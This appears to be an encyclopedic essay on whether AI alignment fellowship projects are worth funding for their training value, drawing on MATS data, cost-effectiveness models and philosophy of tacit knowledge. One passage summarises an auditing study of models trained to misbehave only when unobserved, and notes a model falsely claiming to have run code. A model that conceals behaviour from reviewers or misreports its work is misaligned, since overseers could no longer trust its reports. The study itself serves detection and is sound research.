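# Research projects justified as training grounds for future alignment researchers

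## Background: alignment research and the people being trained for it

Alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and on detecting when they do not. Some of this work looks like engineering, such as when a researcher changes how a company trains a language model and measures whether the model deceives users less often. Some looks more like auditing, where one team trains a bad habit into a model and another team tries to find it. A smaller part is mathematics. Alignment researchers work at AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, small non-profits such as Redwood Research, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and universities.

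Most newcomers learn alignment research by doing a project under an experienced researcher, mainly in a doctorate or a fellowship. In a doctorate, the older of the two, a student spends several years at a university under a supervisor, usually works on part of the supervisor's agenda, and has to finish with a thesis that adds something new. A fellowship is a fixed-term programme, usually lasting some months, in which a junior researcher does a project under a mentor. The two have much in common (MATS, a large fellowship, compares applying to its mentors with applying to PhD supervisors in its *Frequently asked questions*), but a fellowship is much faster. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) describes how one applicant gave up a place on a master's course at Carnegie Mellon because a fellowship offered a quicker way into the field.

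Research fellowships have multiplied, and by the spring of 2026 more than 20 were running in AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment, AI governance and security. People who run such programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year and estimated that a few thousand researchers were already working in the field. Both figures are rough, and the first probably includes some people more than once, since a newcomer may take two or three programmes in a row. Even so, a single year's intake is a sizeable fraction of the existing workforce, and the field spends a lot of its effort on fellows' projects.

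### Getting a place

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is one of these programmes. MATS (2026) counted over 500 researchers who had taken part since late 2021. For summer 2026 it planned its largest cohort up to then, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors (MATS, *Summer 2026*). The numbers below come from MATS's analysis of that cohort's admissions, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

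| Stage, summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Drew an invitation to a test or interview, or got further | 519 | 23.6% |
| Made at least one mentor team's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

At the first stage applicants described their background and motivation and picked broad research areas, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum bar. Language models then scored the remaining applications against written rubrics. For the empirical track, by far the largest, half of the score came from research skills, 35% from technical ability and 15% from what MATS labels soft skills, as MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* sets out. Some applicants reached the mentors by other routes, for instance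 on the strength of a coding test. (MATS also gives a figure of about 600 for the number who got this far. That seems to be the empirical track alone, which sent 638.)

Mentors began reading applications only at this point. Applicants wrote separate answers for each "stream", a mentor or group of mentors with a shared agenda, and each stream ranked its own applicants. Many of the empirical streams also set a test of research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing and which results to trust. About 394 people took it, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*. The applicant who turned down Carnegie Mellon applied one cohort later, spent 35 to 40 hours on the process and was rejected by eight of nine streams. MATS (2026) describes selection from applications as "fundamentally noisy".

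One stream included some training before the final selection. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) announced a five-week online programme for about 32 candidates. Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), would then choose his fellows from this group. Candidates he didn't choose would still have had five weeks of practice.

MATS advertised a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing to those admitted that summer, plus housing, meals and travel. Fellows could expect at least an hour a week with a mentor and help from a research manager, a staff member who follows the work and steps in when it stalls. The main programme lasts about twelve weeks. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan around the middle and present their work at a symposium at the end. About three quarters then continue into a funded extension of six to twelve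 months, for which they need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement.

### One project, from January to the final paper

Boyd Kane joined the cohort before that one, which had 87 fellows and ran from January to March 2026. According to his online profile, he had written software for satellites and held a master's degree in computer science and robotics. In *The serious people are in War Mode* (Kane, 2026), he writes that he had no formal research experience, had no first-author paper at a leading conference, and had never used a GPU, the type of chip used to train and run AI models. His mentors were Alex Turner, then at Google DeepMind, and Alex Cloud of Anthropic.

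The team spent about five of its twelve weeks looking for an idea. It ran small experiments to test possible lines of work and dropped most of them. Kane thinks most teams explored for two weeks at most. Every Thursday, he and his teammate, Jo Jiao of the University of Chicago, had just under an hour to present the week's results and plan the next week with their mentors. He found these meetings valuable and sometimes crushing, since he could learn that a full day's work "was doomed from the start".

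MATS (2026) lists the two's talk at the 28 March symposium, on using a restricted kind of training to uncover misaligned models, among the spotlight presentations. Kane stayed on as an extension fellow, and the work became a paper, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026). It addresses the problem that a model may misbehave only in situations that nobody auditing it thought to test. They train the model briefly on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour while letting only a small random share of its trainable parameters change, typically 3 to 25%. A model that already has the behaviour should start to show it openly despite this restriction, while a model without it should struggle to learn it. To compare cases, they divide the score a model reaches under restricted training by the score it reaches with no restriction.

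Restricted training was first tested on five pairs of small models. In each pair, one model had learned to misbehave only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. Ten standard attacks failed to tell the two models apart, but restricted training succeeded for all five behaviours. The next test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a publicly available model that other researchers had caught falsely claiming to have run code. With 5% of the parameters free to change, the ratio was 0.64 for that behaviour and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which those researchers had looked for in the model but not found.

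Kane and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor using their method has to guess the behaviour in advance and supply examples of it. They also acknowledge that they did not establish how often the method raises a false alarm or misses a real case, or compare it with rival methods in a realistic audit. The method is promising, but nobody has yet shown that it is better than the tools auditors already have. That is a respectable outcome for a project whose two main workers were fellows, but it leaves room to argue about whether the findings alone justified the money, time and mentors' attention.

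### What a project leaves behind

Kane also developed as a researcher during those months. He began with no experience of GPUs and ended with a system for running many experiments across several machines. According to the paper's contribution statement, he designed, ran and wrote up most of its experiments. Over dinner with other fellows, he learned that other people were already pursuing two of his ideas, which he estimates saved him from two dead ends. He could also now ask researchers directly about their papers. He left with evidence of his ability in the form of a paper, a reference from well-known mentors, and the right to call himself a MATS fellow, which he says led to opportunities.

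These four things don't always occur together. A project can find nothing and still teach a great deal, or produce a strong paper while the junior participant mostly follows instructions. Evidence of ability differs from the other three because it makes nobody more able. A reference helps an employer pick the right person but doesn't change the work that person does. Contacts are also hard to classify, because the dinner conversation helped the current project and the acquaintances will help the next one.

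People in the field already treat training and research as separate outcomes, at least in how they present themselves. MATS advertises that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, and next to that it reports more than 215 research publications in four years. Turner's page for prospective fellows has one list of the jobs his former fellows hold and another of their research. On an opportunities board for the effective altruism movement, the entry *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* lists "skill-building" and "direct high impact" as distinct routes to doing good. In a testimonial on MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, the former fellow Naci Cankaya credits the programme with improving his career, research experience, network and confidence, but doesn't mention his findings. MATS chose that quotation, so it is decent evidence of what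 MATS thinks will attract applicants but poor evidence of how much fellows gain on average.

Not every project ends in a publication. When MATS followed up with its spring 2024 extension fellows, 75% had published results in some form, including forum posts and code as well as papers. Judged only by their findings, the remaining quarter's projects would look almost worthless.

The direct value of a project is the worth of its findings, whether a professor or a beginner produced them. Its training value is the worth of what it adds to its participants' later work through skill, judgment and contacts. This excludes lessons they would have learned just as soon elsewhere.

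In an invented case, Lena, a physics graduate, spends a twelve-week fellowship testing whether a published lie detector for language models, built on one family of models, also works on a second. In week four it scores 97%. Her mentor asks what else differs between the true and false answers, and Lena discovers that the false ones are longer and that the detector has been measuring length. Once she matches the lengths, the score falls to 61%. In week nine another group publishes the same test, done properly, on six families of models, which makes her write-up redundant. A year later she is working on an audit team whose new detector scores 96%. She insists on matching the lengths before the team trusts the result, the score drops sharply, and the team avoids clearing a model that should be held back. Her fellowship project had almost no direct value, but its training value was high, provided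 that she would not have learned the same lesson with less effort in her first month on the new job.

The case is easy to judge because we know the outcome, but whoever picks the project has to decide beforehand, and several people may be involved. A funder who pays for Lena's twelve weeks could have spent the same money on an experienced researcher. Her mentor gives up hours that are scarce across the field, and Lena gives up whatever else she could have done that summer. Who chooses the project varies even within MATS. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction. In the large joint stream, researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch dozens of projects, and fellows get about a week to try some before stating their preferences. Turner and Cloud encouraged their fellows to pursue their own ideas.

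Almost any project teaches its participants something, and nobody objects to that as a bonus. People disagree about when a funder, mentor or trainee is justified in choosing a project mainly for its training value, even though an alternative would probably produce better findings.

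## The argument for valuing a project by the researcher it produces

Choosing a project mainly for its training value is a good trade only if six things are true.

1. *The project makes the person better than they would otherwise have become.* The right comparison is with the same person a few years later, had they done something else. Lena, whose lie detector turned out to measure length, obviously knew more after her fellowship than before it, but she might have learned as much in the job that followed. The premise is also false if the programme simply admitted people who were going to do well anyway, and a list of successful alumni looks the same in either case.

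2. *The gain carries over to important problems.* Asking what else differs between two sets of answers is a useful habit in almost any audit. Knowing the quirks of one small model isn't. A project can make someone quick at tidy experiments and leave them no better at research on which a company's decision to release a model depends.

3. *The person stays in the field and adds to it.* Some trainees leave, perhaps for better-paid work on making models more capable. Others stay but take a post that an equally good candidate would have filled, in which case the field may be no larger than before.

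4. *There is time to use the gain.* Training pays off a year at a time. It is worth little if developers make the decisions that matter before the trainee is ready, or if AI systems can soon do what she learned to do.

5. *The gain exceeds the cost.* A project uses up the mentor's hours, the trainee's own time and somebody's money. This premise fails most easily when the mentor is one of the few people who could be doing something far more valuable.

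6. *No available project offers as much training and better findings.* Lena could have learned to match the lengths while testing a detector that an audit team was about to use. If such a project was open to her, the lesson gives no reason to prefer the one she did. People can easily overlook this, because any project that taught somebody something looks worthwhile afterwards.

The philosopher Toby Ord worked out part of this argument for the Global Priorities Project in 2014. Because he expected work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) to take decades, he recommended spending more of the next decade on setting a course, self-improvement and growth. That decade ended in 2024, so someone who accepts all of his reasoning could still conclude that little time is left for investing in skills.

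A newer argument is based on not knowing what to work on. In *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* (2025), a grantmaker calls talent one of the most robust investments available while nobody has a clear strategy for AI safety. A finding about one kind of model may be useless in two years, whereas a good researcher can switch to whatever turns out to matter. This is an advantage only if the researcher's skills carry over to the new work.

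### A formula and some illustrative numbers

A rough formula combines the premises:

net value = D + (g × p × H) − M − A

Each term is measured in research-years, where one research-year is what a competent alignment researcher achieves in a year. D is the direct value of the findings. The middle term is the training value. In it, g is how much more the trainee achieves in each later year because of the project, p is the chance that they stay on important work, and H is the horizon, the number of years in which their later work can still affect how advanced AI turns out. M is the value of the mentor's time, and A is what the trainee would otherwise have achieved in the same weeks.

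The values here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose D is 0.05, which makes the findings worth about two and a half weeks of a competent researcher's work. Suppose the project also raises the trainee's output by 0.1 research-years a year, or about five weeks' work, that she has a 70% chance of staying, and that her work can matter for five years. Let A be 0.05 and M be 0.2. That value of M fits a mentor who puts in 80 hours of a 2,000-hour working year and whose time is worth five times that of a competent researcher.

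| Case | g | p | H | g × p × H | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.10 | 0.70 | 5 | 0.35 | +0.15 |
| Horizon of two years | 0.10 | 0.70 | 2 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Most of the apparent gain was selection | 0.03 | 0.70 | 5 | 0.105 | −0.095 |
| g, p and H each a fifth lower | 0.08 | 0.56 | 4 | 0.179 | −0.021 |

The findings are equally good in all four rows. On findings alone, the project loses a fifth of a research-year, which the training has to make up. With the other starting values unchanged, the training makes up this loss if the horizon is at least 2.9 years, if g is at least 0.057, or if the chance of staying is at least 40%. The last row is the surprising one. Being a little too hopeful about all three inputs turns a gain into a loss, because the errors multiply.

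Mentor time matters just as much. If a mentor gives 20 hours instead of 80, M falls to 0.05 and all four cases are positive. But less mentoring probably also means less learning, so a funder can't cut M and assume g will stay the same.

The formula also leaves out money. A MATS fellow's stipend and computing budget came to $27,000 in summer 2026. If $500,000 pays for a year of a good scientist's work, $27,000 would have bought about 0.05 research-years. Subtracting that lowers the starting case from +0.15 to about +0.10, without counting housing and staff costs.

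A positive result shows only that the project is better than what the mentor and trainee would otherwise have done. Suppose the same mentor could offer a second project that teaches slightly less (g = 0.09) but has better findings (D = 0.15). Its net value is +0.215, so it is the better choice despite offering less training. The sixth premise is therefore only a minimum test. It rules out a project when an alternative is at least as good for training and better for findings, but an alternative can also be better overall if it is a little worse at one and much better at the other.

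Averages can hide a few very large gains. Marius Hobbhahn paused his doctorate, took part in MATS in early 2023, concluded that nobody was testing models for deceptive alignment (good behaviour that conceals other aims), and founded Apollo Research. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS and many similar programmes, tells his story in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026). If 99 fellows in a cohort of 100 gain 0.03 each and one gains 10, the average gain is 0.13, and the cohort is a good investment even though 99 of the projects lose value. But someone able to found a research organisation is also more likely than most to have done well without the programme.

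The same grantmaker describes what funders call the multiplier effect. Spending some time bringing an equally talented friend into the field for the rest of their career, rather than doing direct work, would almost double your lifetime contribution. The grantmaker adds that this depends on how good your own work would have been and on how easily you can persuade people as talented as you.

This argument is about recruiting people, and it doesn't fully apply to training them. Someone who would otherwise have done nothing for alignment can add up to a full research-year every year, ten times the starting value of g. A fellow who was already determined to enter the field adds only g. We also shouldn't credit a project with the effects of the rest of the fellowship. If the other fellows and the mentor's reference would have brought Lena into the field whatever she worked on, they are a reason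 to run the fellowship but not to test that particular lie detector.

### Gains to the trainee, the employer and the field

Suppose Lena's fellowship wins her the post on the audit team ahead of another candidate, Tomas. She gains the difference in pay, interest and prospects between this job and her next best offer. Her employer gains only the extra work she does compared with Tomas, plus whatever time a trusted mentor's reference saved in hiring. If she achieves 1.1 research-years a year and he would have achieved 1.05, the extra work is 0.05 research-years a year.

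The field's gain depends on what Tomas does next. If he goes into finance, the field is also only 0.05 better off each year, although a survey of alumni would record one more alignment researcher. If he takes a post that would otherwise have stayed empty, the field gains almost a whole researcher. It therefore matters a great deal whether jobs or good candidates are scarcer, and neither Lena nor her employer has much reason to find out.

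The field can also gain more than either of them. If Lena shows researchers at another company how length caused errors in her detector, they can correct theirs, and nobody pays her for it. If she moves to that company, her first employer loses the benefit of having trained her, but the field doesn't. Employers have little incentive to pay for skills that workers can take to a competitor, so charities and governments have a good reason to pay instead. They should count g and p for the field as a whole, after subtracting what people like Tomas would have done.

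### The Center for AI Safety's models

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, attempted this kind of accounting in 2023. It commissioned models of several field-building programmes and published them with their code. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) compares four ways of attracting students:

- the Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme with scholarships for selected high-school students;
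- MLSS, the Center's own summer course for undergraduates, since discontinued;
- a well-funded student group at a leading university;
- stipends for undergraduates doing safety research.

The modellers measure the programme's benefit in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a full-time year of research done now, at peak productivity, by a scientist of average ability for machine learning. The research must be on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them. To convert each participant's work into QARYs, the modellers multiply hours, type of job, ability, relevance of topic, productivity, a discount for later work and the chance of still being in AI research, then add up the results over 60 years. The benefit is the difference between the totals with and without the programme.

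Their introductory example has ten undergraduates and a budget of $200,000. Each student has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, graduates in two years and works until year 60. The programme leads those who become scientists to work on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. Each student is then worth 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, and the programme produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

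The modellers added their assumptions about the real programmes in stages. They started with costs and numbers of participants, and kept everything else from the example. They then added each programme's effect on the odds of a research career and weighted the jobs, counting a professor as ten scientists and an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of a scientist. Next they added ability and topic. Finally, they adjusted for lower productivity early in a career, for people leaving AI research, and for time.

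| QARYs per $1 million | Cost and numbers | With career odds and jobs | With ability and topic | With productivity, leaving and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | 15 | 39 | 340 | 4.7 |
| MLSS | 190 | 270 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Student group | 520 | 470 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Undergraduate stipends | 560 | 2,600 | 18,000 | 340 |
| Funding a scientist for a year | – | – | – | 170 |
| Funding a doctoral student for five years | – | – | – | 35 |

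In the final column, the stipends are twice as cost-effective as funding a scientist directly, and the Atlas Fellowship is far behind, mainly because it cost so much per participant. The modellers assume that the scientist and the doctoral student each have ten times average ability and work on trojans (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off), which the Center considered ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness.

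The figure for the doctoral student is especially useful here because it counts only work done during the funding, and so leaves out the value of training. At $250,000 for five years, the student produces 8.7 QARYs, while the same money spent on the scientist would produce about 42. To match that, the training would have to be worth about 33 QARYs. A rough calculation, using the modellers' value for an average graduate's career and their discount for time, suggests that the doctorate would have to raise the value of the student's later work by about a third. A tenth would not be enough, however long the career. A doctorate could more plausibly close the gap by moving someone from an irrelevant topic to an important one than by making them slightly better at research they would have done anyway.

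The models as a whole are built on that kind of change. In them, programmes produce QARYs by improving people's odds of a research career and moving them towards topics the Center favours. The figure for ability describes the people a programme attracts, and the published account doesn't describe any programme as raising it. The models therefore give some information about recruitment and p, but almost none about g, which a project's training value mostly depends on.

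### How far the results depend on the assumptions

The modellers discount the value of research by 20% for each year it is delayed. They argue that new research areas often grow exponentially, so early contributors have more influence, and they consider even 30% plausible. At 20%, six years of research done eight years from now are worth about as much as one year today. In the illustrative formula, the same discount makes a five-year horizon count as about 3.4 years and reduces the net value from +0.15 to about +0.04. People who think the best safety work has to wait for more advanced models would use a lower rate or even a negative one. The student group, whose members include doctoral students close to doing research, ranks first among the four student programmes at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones.

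Judgements about topics matter even more. In these models, a 10% chance of moving someone to a topic 100 times as relevant is worth the same as a 1% chance of moving them to one 1,000 times as relevant. The modellers say that switching between two reasonable views about relevance could change a programme's estimated impact a thousandfold, whereas the best and worst student programmes differ only about 70-fold. Changes to job prospects, wages and fixed costs made much less difference.

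The Center also applied the method to events for working researchers. It estimated that a $5,200 social at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, produced 150 QARYs. Its estimate for a year's work by the exceptional scientist, which cost $500,000, was 84. The social's estimate is so high because the modellers assume a very small shift in what several hundred people work on and count it over many years. When readers asked how they had estimated such shifts, the modellers said they had asked people with experience of the events what participants worked on before and after, then applied the Center's views about which topics matter. They said they would rather have surveyed participants.

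They were equally frank about the student programmes, describing the assumptions as "first-pass guesses", mostly made after a short moment of thought. They hadn't been able to discuss the values for Atlas with its main organisers. The models are useful for identifying which disagreements matter, but the rankings are too fragile for a funder to use in deciding where to put money.

### Estimates since 2023

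Arb Research, a consultancy, came closer to measuring outcomes in its 2024 assessment of AI Safety Camp, where newcomers work on projects in teams. It looked up the careers of 101 participants from three camps, identified those who did more safety research afterwards, and judged whether they would have succeeded without the camp. It concluded that 5–10% of participants plausibly became researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. This is better evidence than a guess made before the programme starts, but it still relies on an assessor's opinion of what each person would have done otherwise.

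In the discussion of the report, Arb converted the result into the Center's unit, quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), by assuming that each new researcher contributes ten of them after discounting. At $30,000 per researcher, this gives 333 QARYs per $1 million, almost exactly the Center's figure for undergraduate stipends. This agreement only weakly supports either estimate, because the ten years are an assumption and using two instead gives 67 QARYs per $1 million.

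In 2023 Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, 60% listed something that its capacity-building team was funding among their top four influences. University groups were named most often, by 25%, while 2% named MATS, which was then still new. The survey is good evidence that such programmes affect careers, but it can't show how large the effect is, because it left out people who went through the same programmes and never entered the field. Respondents also weren't asked whether a particular project had made anyone a better researcher.

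The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Its grantmaker believes that many recent hires in technical and policy jobs would do more good by building up the field, but admits to having no rigorous method for comparing the two kinds of work. The grantmaker interviewed Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who described MATS and Redwood as two different philosophies for getting more technical safety research done. He thought it very unclear which had worked better, but judged MATS to be at least competitive.

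## How research is learned, and whether the project must aim at a real result

The first premise of the argument is that a project makes someone a better researcher than they would otherwise have become. Courses and textbooks cost far less than projects, so the premise holds only if people learn something by doing research that they can't learn by reading about it.

### Why written instructions aren't enough

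Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, called this kind of knowledge tacit. One of his examples was a skier, who controls his whole body on the way down a slope but couldn't state the principles that keep him upright. Polanyi thought science was similar. In a passage from his *Personal Knowledge* that Times Higher Education quotes, he calls a scientist's methods "the maxims of an art". "Rule out other explanations" is a good maxim, but knowing which other explanations are worth testing takes some skill. Polanyi concluded that people learn the art through contact with someone who practises it, and from examples more than from rules.

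Around 1970, several laboratories were trying to copy a new carbon dioxide laser, the TEA laser, from good descriptions in the journals. In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins reports that no scientist got one working from written sources alone, or by learning from a middleman who hadn't built one. Learners needed contact with a successful builder, but even then they sometimes failed, and they couldn't tell whether they had learned enough until they switched the laser on.

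In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explains why lasers built from a circuit diagram failed. The laser needs a large, heavy capacitor, which stores electric charge. Builders naturally stood it on the bench, but this made the wire to the top electrode too long, and the wire's inductance (its opposition to rapid changes in current) kept the laser from working. Visitors to a laboratory with a working laser saw a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, and they could copy the frame without knowing why it mattered.

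Another of Collins's cases is closer to what people mean by judgment. For about 20 years, physicists at Moscow State University claimed that vibrations in sapphire crystals die away extremely slowly. They reported values of up to 400 million for the quality factor, which measures this, while nobody elsewhere had got above about 50 million. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes how a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in 1998 and then twice hosted a Moscow physicist for a week. At the end of his second visit, in June 1999, they measured more than 100 million.

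The leader of the Glasgow group told Collins that the main thing they had learned was patience. They used to be tempted to accept a figure if several runs in one morning produced it, but their visitor would go on making tiny changes for days before he believed it. He also spent less time on each run. The group had been pumping air out of the chamber for two and a half hours before every measurement, and he halved that, because a poorer vacuum was good enough for finding the best set-up. A published paper would be unlikely to mention the vacuum in exploratory runs. Collins calls one source of such gaps "mismatched salience". An experiment has countless variables, and the expert doesn't realise that the learner needs to be told about one of them, while the learner doesn't know to ask.

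Unlike laser builders, alignment researchers can often publish their code, data and models, so a reader can run exactly the same experiment. Few researchers will fail because of a detail like a wire that is too long. The Glasgow lesson is more relevant to them, because someone can download a lie detector in a minute and still not know how hard to try to break it before believing its score, or when a run on a small model is good enough. Papers also tend to leave out the experiments that the researchers considered and dropped, even though deciding what to drop took much of the judgment.

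The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave a complementary account in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Physics students often say that they understand a chapter but can't solve the problems at the end of it. Kuhn thought they were still missing part of the physics. The law that force equals mass times acceleration takes one form for a falling stone and another for a pendulum, and there is no general rule for deriving the right form from the law. By working through model problems, which Kuhn called exemplars, students learn to see a new situation as like one they have already solved. Lena did this when she treated her audit team's detector as another case of the one that had measured length. But Kuhn's students learn from problems with known answers, so his account supports learning by doing without showing that the work has to be original research.

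### The parts of the skill

Research skill consists of several abilities, which people learn at very different speeds. Neel Nanda, who has mentored several cohorts of MATS fellows, advises newcomers to sort these abilities by how long it takes to get feedback on them. The waiting times below are based on his estimates, though his list divides the abilities more finely.

| Part of the skill | Feedback that teaches it | Usual wait |
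|---|---|---|
| Execution: writing, running and debugging experiments | The code crashes, or produces a number that can't be right | Minutes to hours |
| Experimental design | The result fits two explanations equally well, or a colleague thinks of a third | Hours to days, longer for subtle flaws |
| Writing | A reader takes away the wrong claim | Days |
| Scoping: deciding what to attempt next and when to stop | A line of work uses up its time and yields nothing | Weeks |
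| Choosing a research problem | Other people build on the answer, or nobody needs it | Months, sometimes years |

A twelve-week fellowship therefore gives much more practice at some research skills than at others. If a fellow gets useful feedback from her code ten times a day, she gets it about 600 times in 60 working days. If she reconsiders the project's direction at a weekly meeting, she does so about twelve times. She may choose a problem only once, and the programme will probably be over before she finds out whether she chose well. Boyd Kane's team spent five weeks exploring, which gave it more practice at choosing than most teams get but left less time for the project it settled on.

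Nanda uses "research taste" to cover every open-ended decision in a project. Choosing problems is the best-known example, but researchers also use taste to decide whether an odd result is worth a week, or which of two experiments would convince a sceptic. He thinks taste consists partly of quick intuition and partly of explicit knowledge, such as how a language model processes text, which lets a researcher explain why an idea is likely to fail. It also requires a view of what the field needs and enough conviction to persist through setbacks, though Nanda warns that conviction usually comes well before accuracy. He believes that talent matters but that people mostly learn taste much as a neural network learns, from many examples with feedback. Research supplies few such examples, which makes taste hard to learn.

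A mentor can give trainees more feedback on their research judgment. Nanda suggests that before each meeting trainees write down what they expect the mentor to advise, then ask about anything that surprised them. They can also list twenty or more project ideas, score each out of ten, and compare their scores with the mentor's. This gives them at least twenty comparisons in an afternoon, whereas waiting to see how the projects turn out would take years. When they read a paper, they can stop after the introduction and guess the method and main results.

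These exercises teach a trainee to predict the mentor's judgments, which is useful only to the extent that the mentor is right. Nanda used to study small models trained on simple algorithmic tasks and was enthusiastic about reverse-engineering models completely. He now advises newcomers against working on those small models and thinks complete reverse-engineering is basically doomed. A fellow who had matched his earlier scores perfectly would have learned preferences that Nanda has since abandoned. He also says many mentors have poor taste to begin with. The outcome of a real project takes much longer to get than a mentor's opinion, but only the outcome can show that the mentor and trainee were both wrong.

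All this comes from one experienced mentor's observation, and nobody seems to have measured how quickly alignment researchers learn each part. The ordering is still plausible, since it follows largely from how long each kind of mistake takes to discover.

### Whether the trainee must want the result

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research set out reasons for practical work on alignment techniques that he expected to fall short for superintelligent systems. One reason was that people and organisations would build abilities they would need for better work later. But he didn't think it healthy to aim only at learning, and added in brackets, without arguing for it, that you get much more of the learning value if you are "really trying to actually do something useful".

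One argument for aiming at a real result is that it gives the trainee a reason to question early success. Suppose Lena had treated her lie detector as an exercise. The code ran and the first score was high, so she could reasonably have written it up and moved on. Only someone who wants to know whether the detector works has a reason to worry that it doesn't. A goal also helps a researcher decide what to leave out. If all that matters is learning, almost any experiment qualifies, since almost all of them teach something, and the trainee never has to practise choosing between them.

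The philosopher Jon Elster developed a more general version of this thought in his 1981 article *States that are essentially by-products*, which describes mental and social states that come about only when people are aiming at something else. For example, a diarist who sets out to be remembered for his unrivalled sincerity has already failed to be sincere.

Elster (1986) used the idea against theories that justify political participation by its educational effect on citizens. He argued that taking part in politics educates people and gives them self-respect only if they are trying to achieve something else, and that these benefits disappear once they become the main purpose. The historian E. P. Thompson had defended a rally by remarking that Chartism, the campaign for the vote in Victorian Britain, was very good for the Chartists, although they never got their Charter. Elster replied that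 it did them good because they thought they might get it. He argued that science, like art, athletics and chess, can be deeply satisfying, but only for people with an independent goal, such as getting it right or beating the opponent.

Elster allowed that an observer may praise an institution afterwards for its side effects, as Tocqueville praised American democracy. But he argued that its designers, even if they privately have those effects in mind, can't coherently give them to participants as the reason for setting it up. If he is right, a funder who chooses an alignment project for its training value, and tells the fellow so, may undermine that training. A former fellow can still reasonably say afterwards that a failed project made her a good researcher.

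Elster's argument works better for self-respect than for skill. The Chartists' self-respect depended on believing in their cause, but someone can learn Spanish, or how to debug code, purely for the sake of knowing it. Announcing an educational purpose doesn't always do harm either. A school can tell children that it runs a chess club to teach concentration, and they will still try hard to win, because what counts as winning doesn't depend on why the school offers chess. MATS also advertises what its fellows learn, and nothing suggests that this makes them stop caring about their results.

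A funder and a fellow can have different reasons for the same project, just as the school and the children have different reasons for the same game. The funder may choose the project mainly for its training value while the fellow works on it for the answer. So the by-product argument limits how the fellow should approach the work, but it doesn't show that the funder is wrong to count the training.

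Elster and Shlegeris also differ on what the goal has to be. For Elster, trying to get the right answer is enough, while Shlegeris wants the trainee to be trying to do something useful. Nanda's advice to beginners fits Elster's view, because it has them seek the truth about questions that may not matter. He tells them to spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, and not to worry about whether the idea is any good. But within each project, they should assume that every finding is false until they have tried hard to refute it.

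### Four hard cases

A trainee who repeats a published experiment knows roughly what she should find, so she can quickly tell from a mismatch that something is wrong. This is good practice in carrying out experiments and in debugging when nothing crashes but the number is slightly off. People building a TEA laser had a similarly clear check, because a working laser's beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. Original research can lack such a check, as in the early search for gravitational waves, which Collins studied next, when physicists disagreed about whether a working detector should detect anything.

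Knowing the answer also affects how long people persist. A physicist told Collins that nobody would believe a helium-neon laser could work unless they already knew it did, because starting one takes so much patience. The Moscow figure had a similar effect in Glasgow, where the group had come to trust the visitor and his colleagues and so kept looking for faults in its own method through months of poor readings. A replication can therefore teach a trainee how much care a good result needs, but not when to give up, because she has good reason to think the result is there. She also doesn't practise choosing a problem, since somebody else chose it.

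These limits apply less when the published result might be wrong. Nanda suggests that beginners repeat a well-known experiment on detecting truth inside language models, using a newer model, and then look for cases where the method fails. Once they start looking for failures, nobody knows the answer in advance, and they have to design their own tests.

**A bootcamp exercise with an answer key.** ARENA, a set of coding tutorials that Nanda recommends, has learners build a small language model and then apply standard techniques for studying its internals. Nobody will use the results, but learners still acquire the techniques, so training can be the sole aim when the skill is execution. Exercises like these can also provide Kuhn's exemplars, the solved problems that later ones will resemble. But whoever wrote the exercise has already decided the question, the method and what counts as finished,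 so learners get little practice at design and none at scoping or choosing problems. Nanda tells people to move on after a month at most.

A mentor can assign an open problem expecting the project to fail, and both mentor and trainee can still sincerely hope it succeeds. If the project has a one-in-ten chance of producing a very useful finding, it may even be worth doing for its direct value alone. It also gives the trainee practice in scoping that a replication can't, because stopping might be the right decision. Nanda thinks it is good for beginners to pursue an idea they are sure of, once or twice, and then discover that they were wrong.

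What a trainee learns from a failed project depends on how it fails. If an experiment shows that the idea rests on a false assumption, she knows what to check for next time. If nothing works after twelve weeks, she can't tell whether the problem was the idea or her code, and she may draw the wrong lesson. Nanda's rule of thumb is to consider changing course after two days without learning anything new. A mentor can also help by writing down beforehand where he expects problems.

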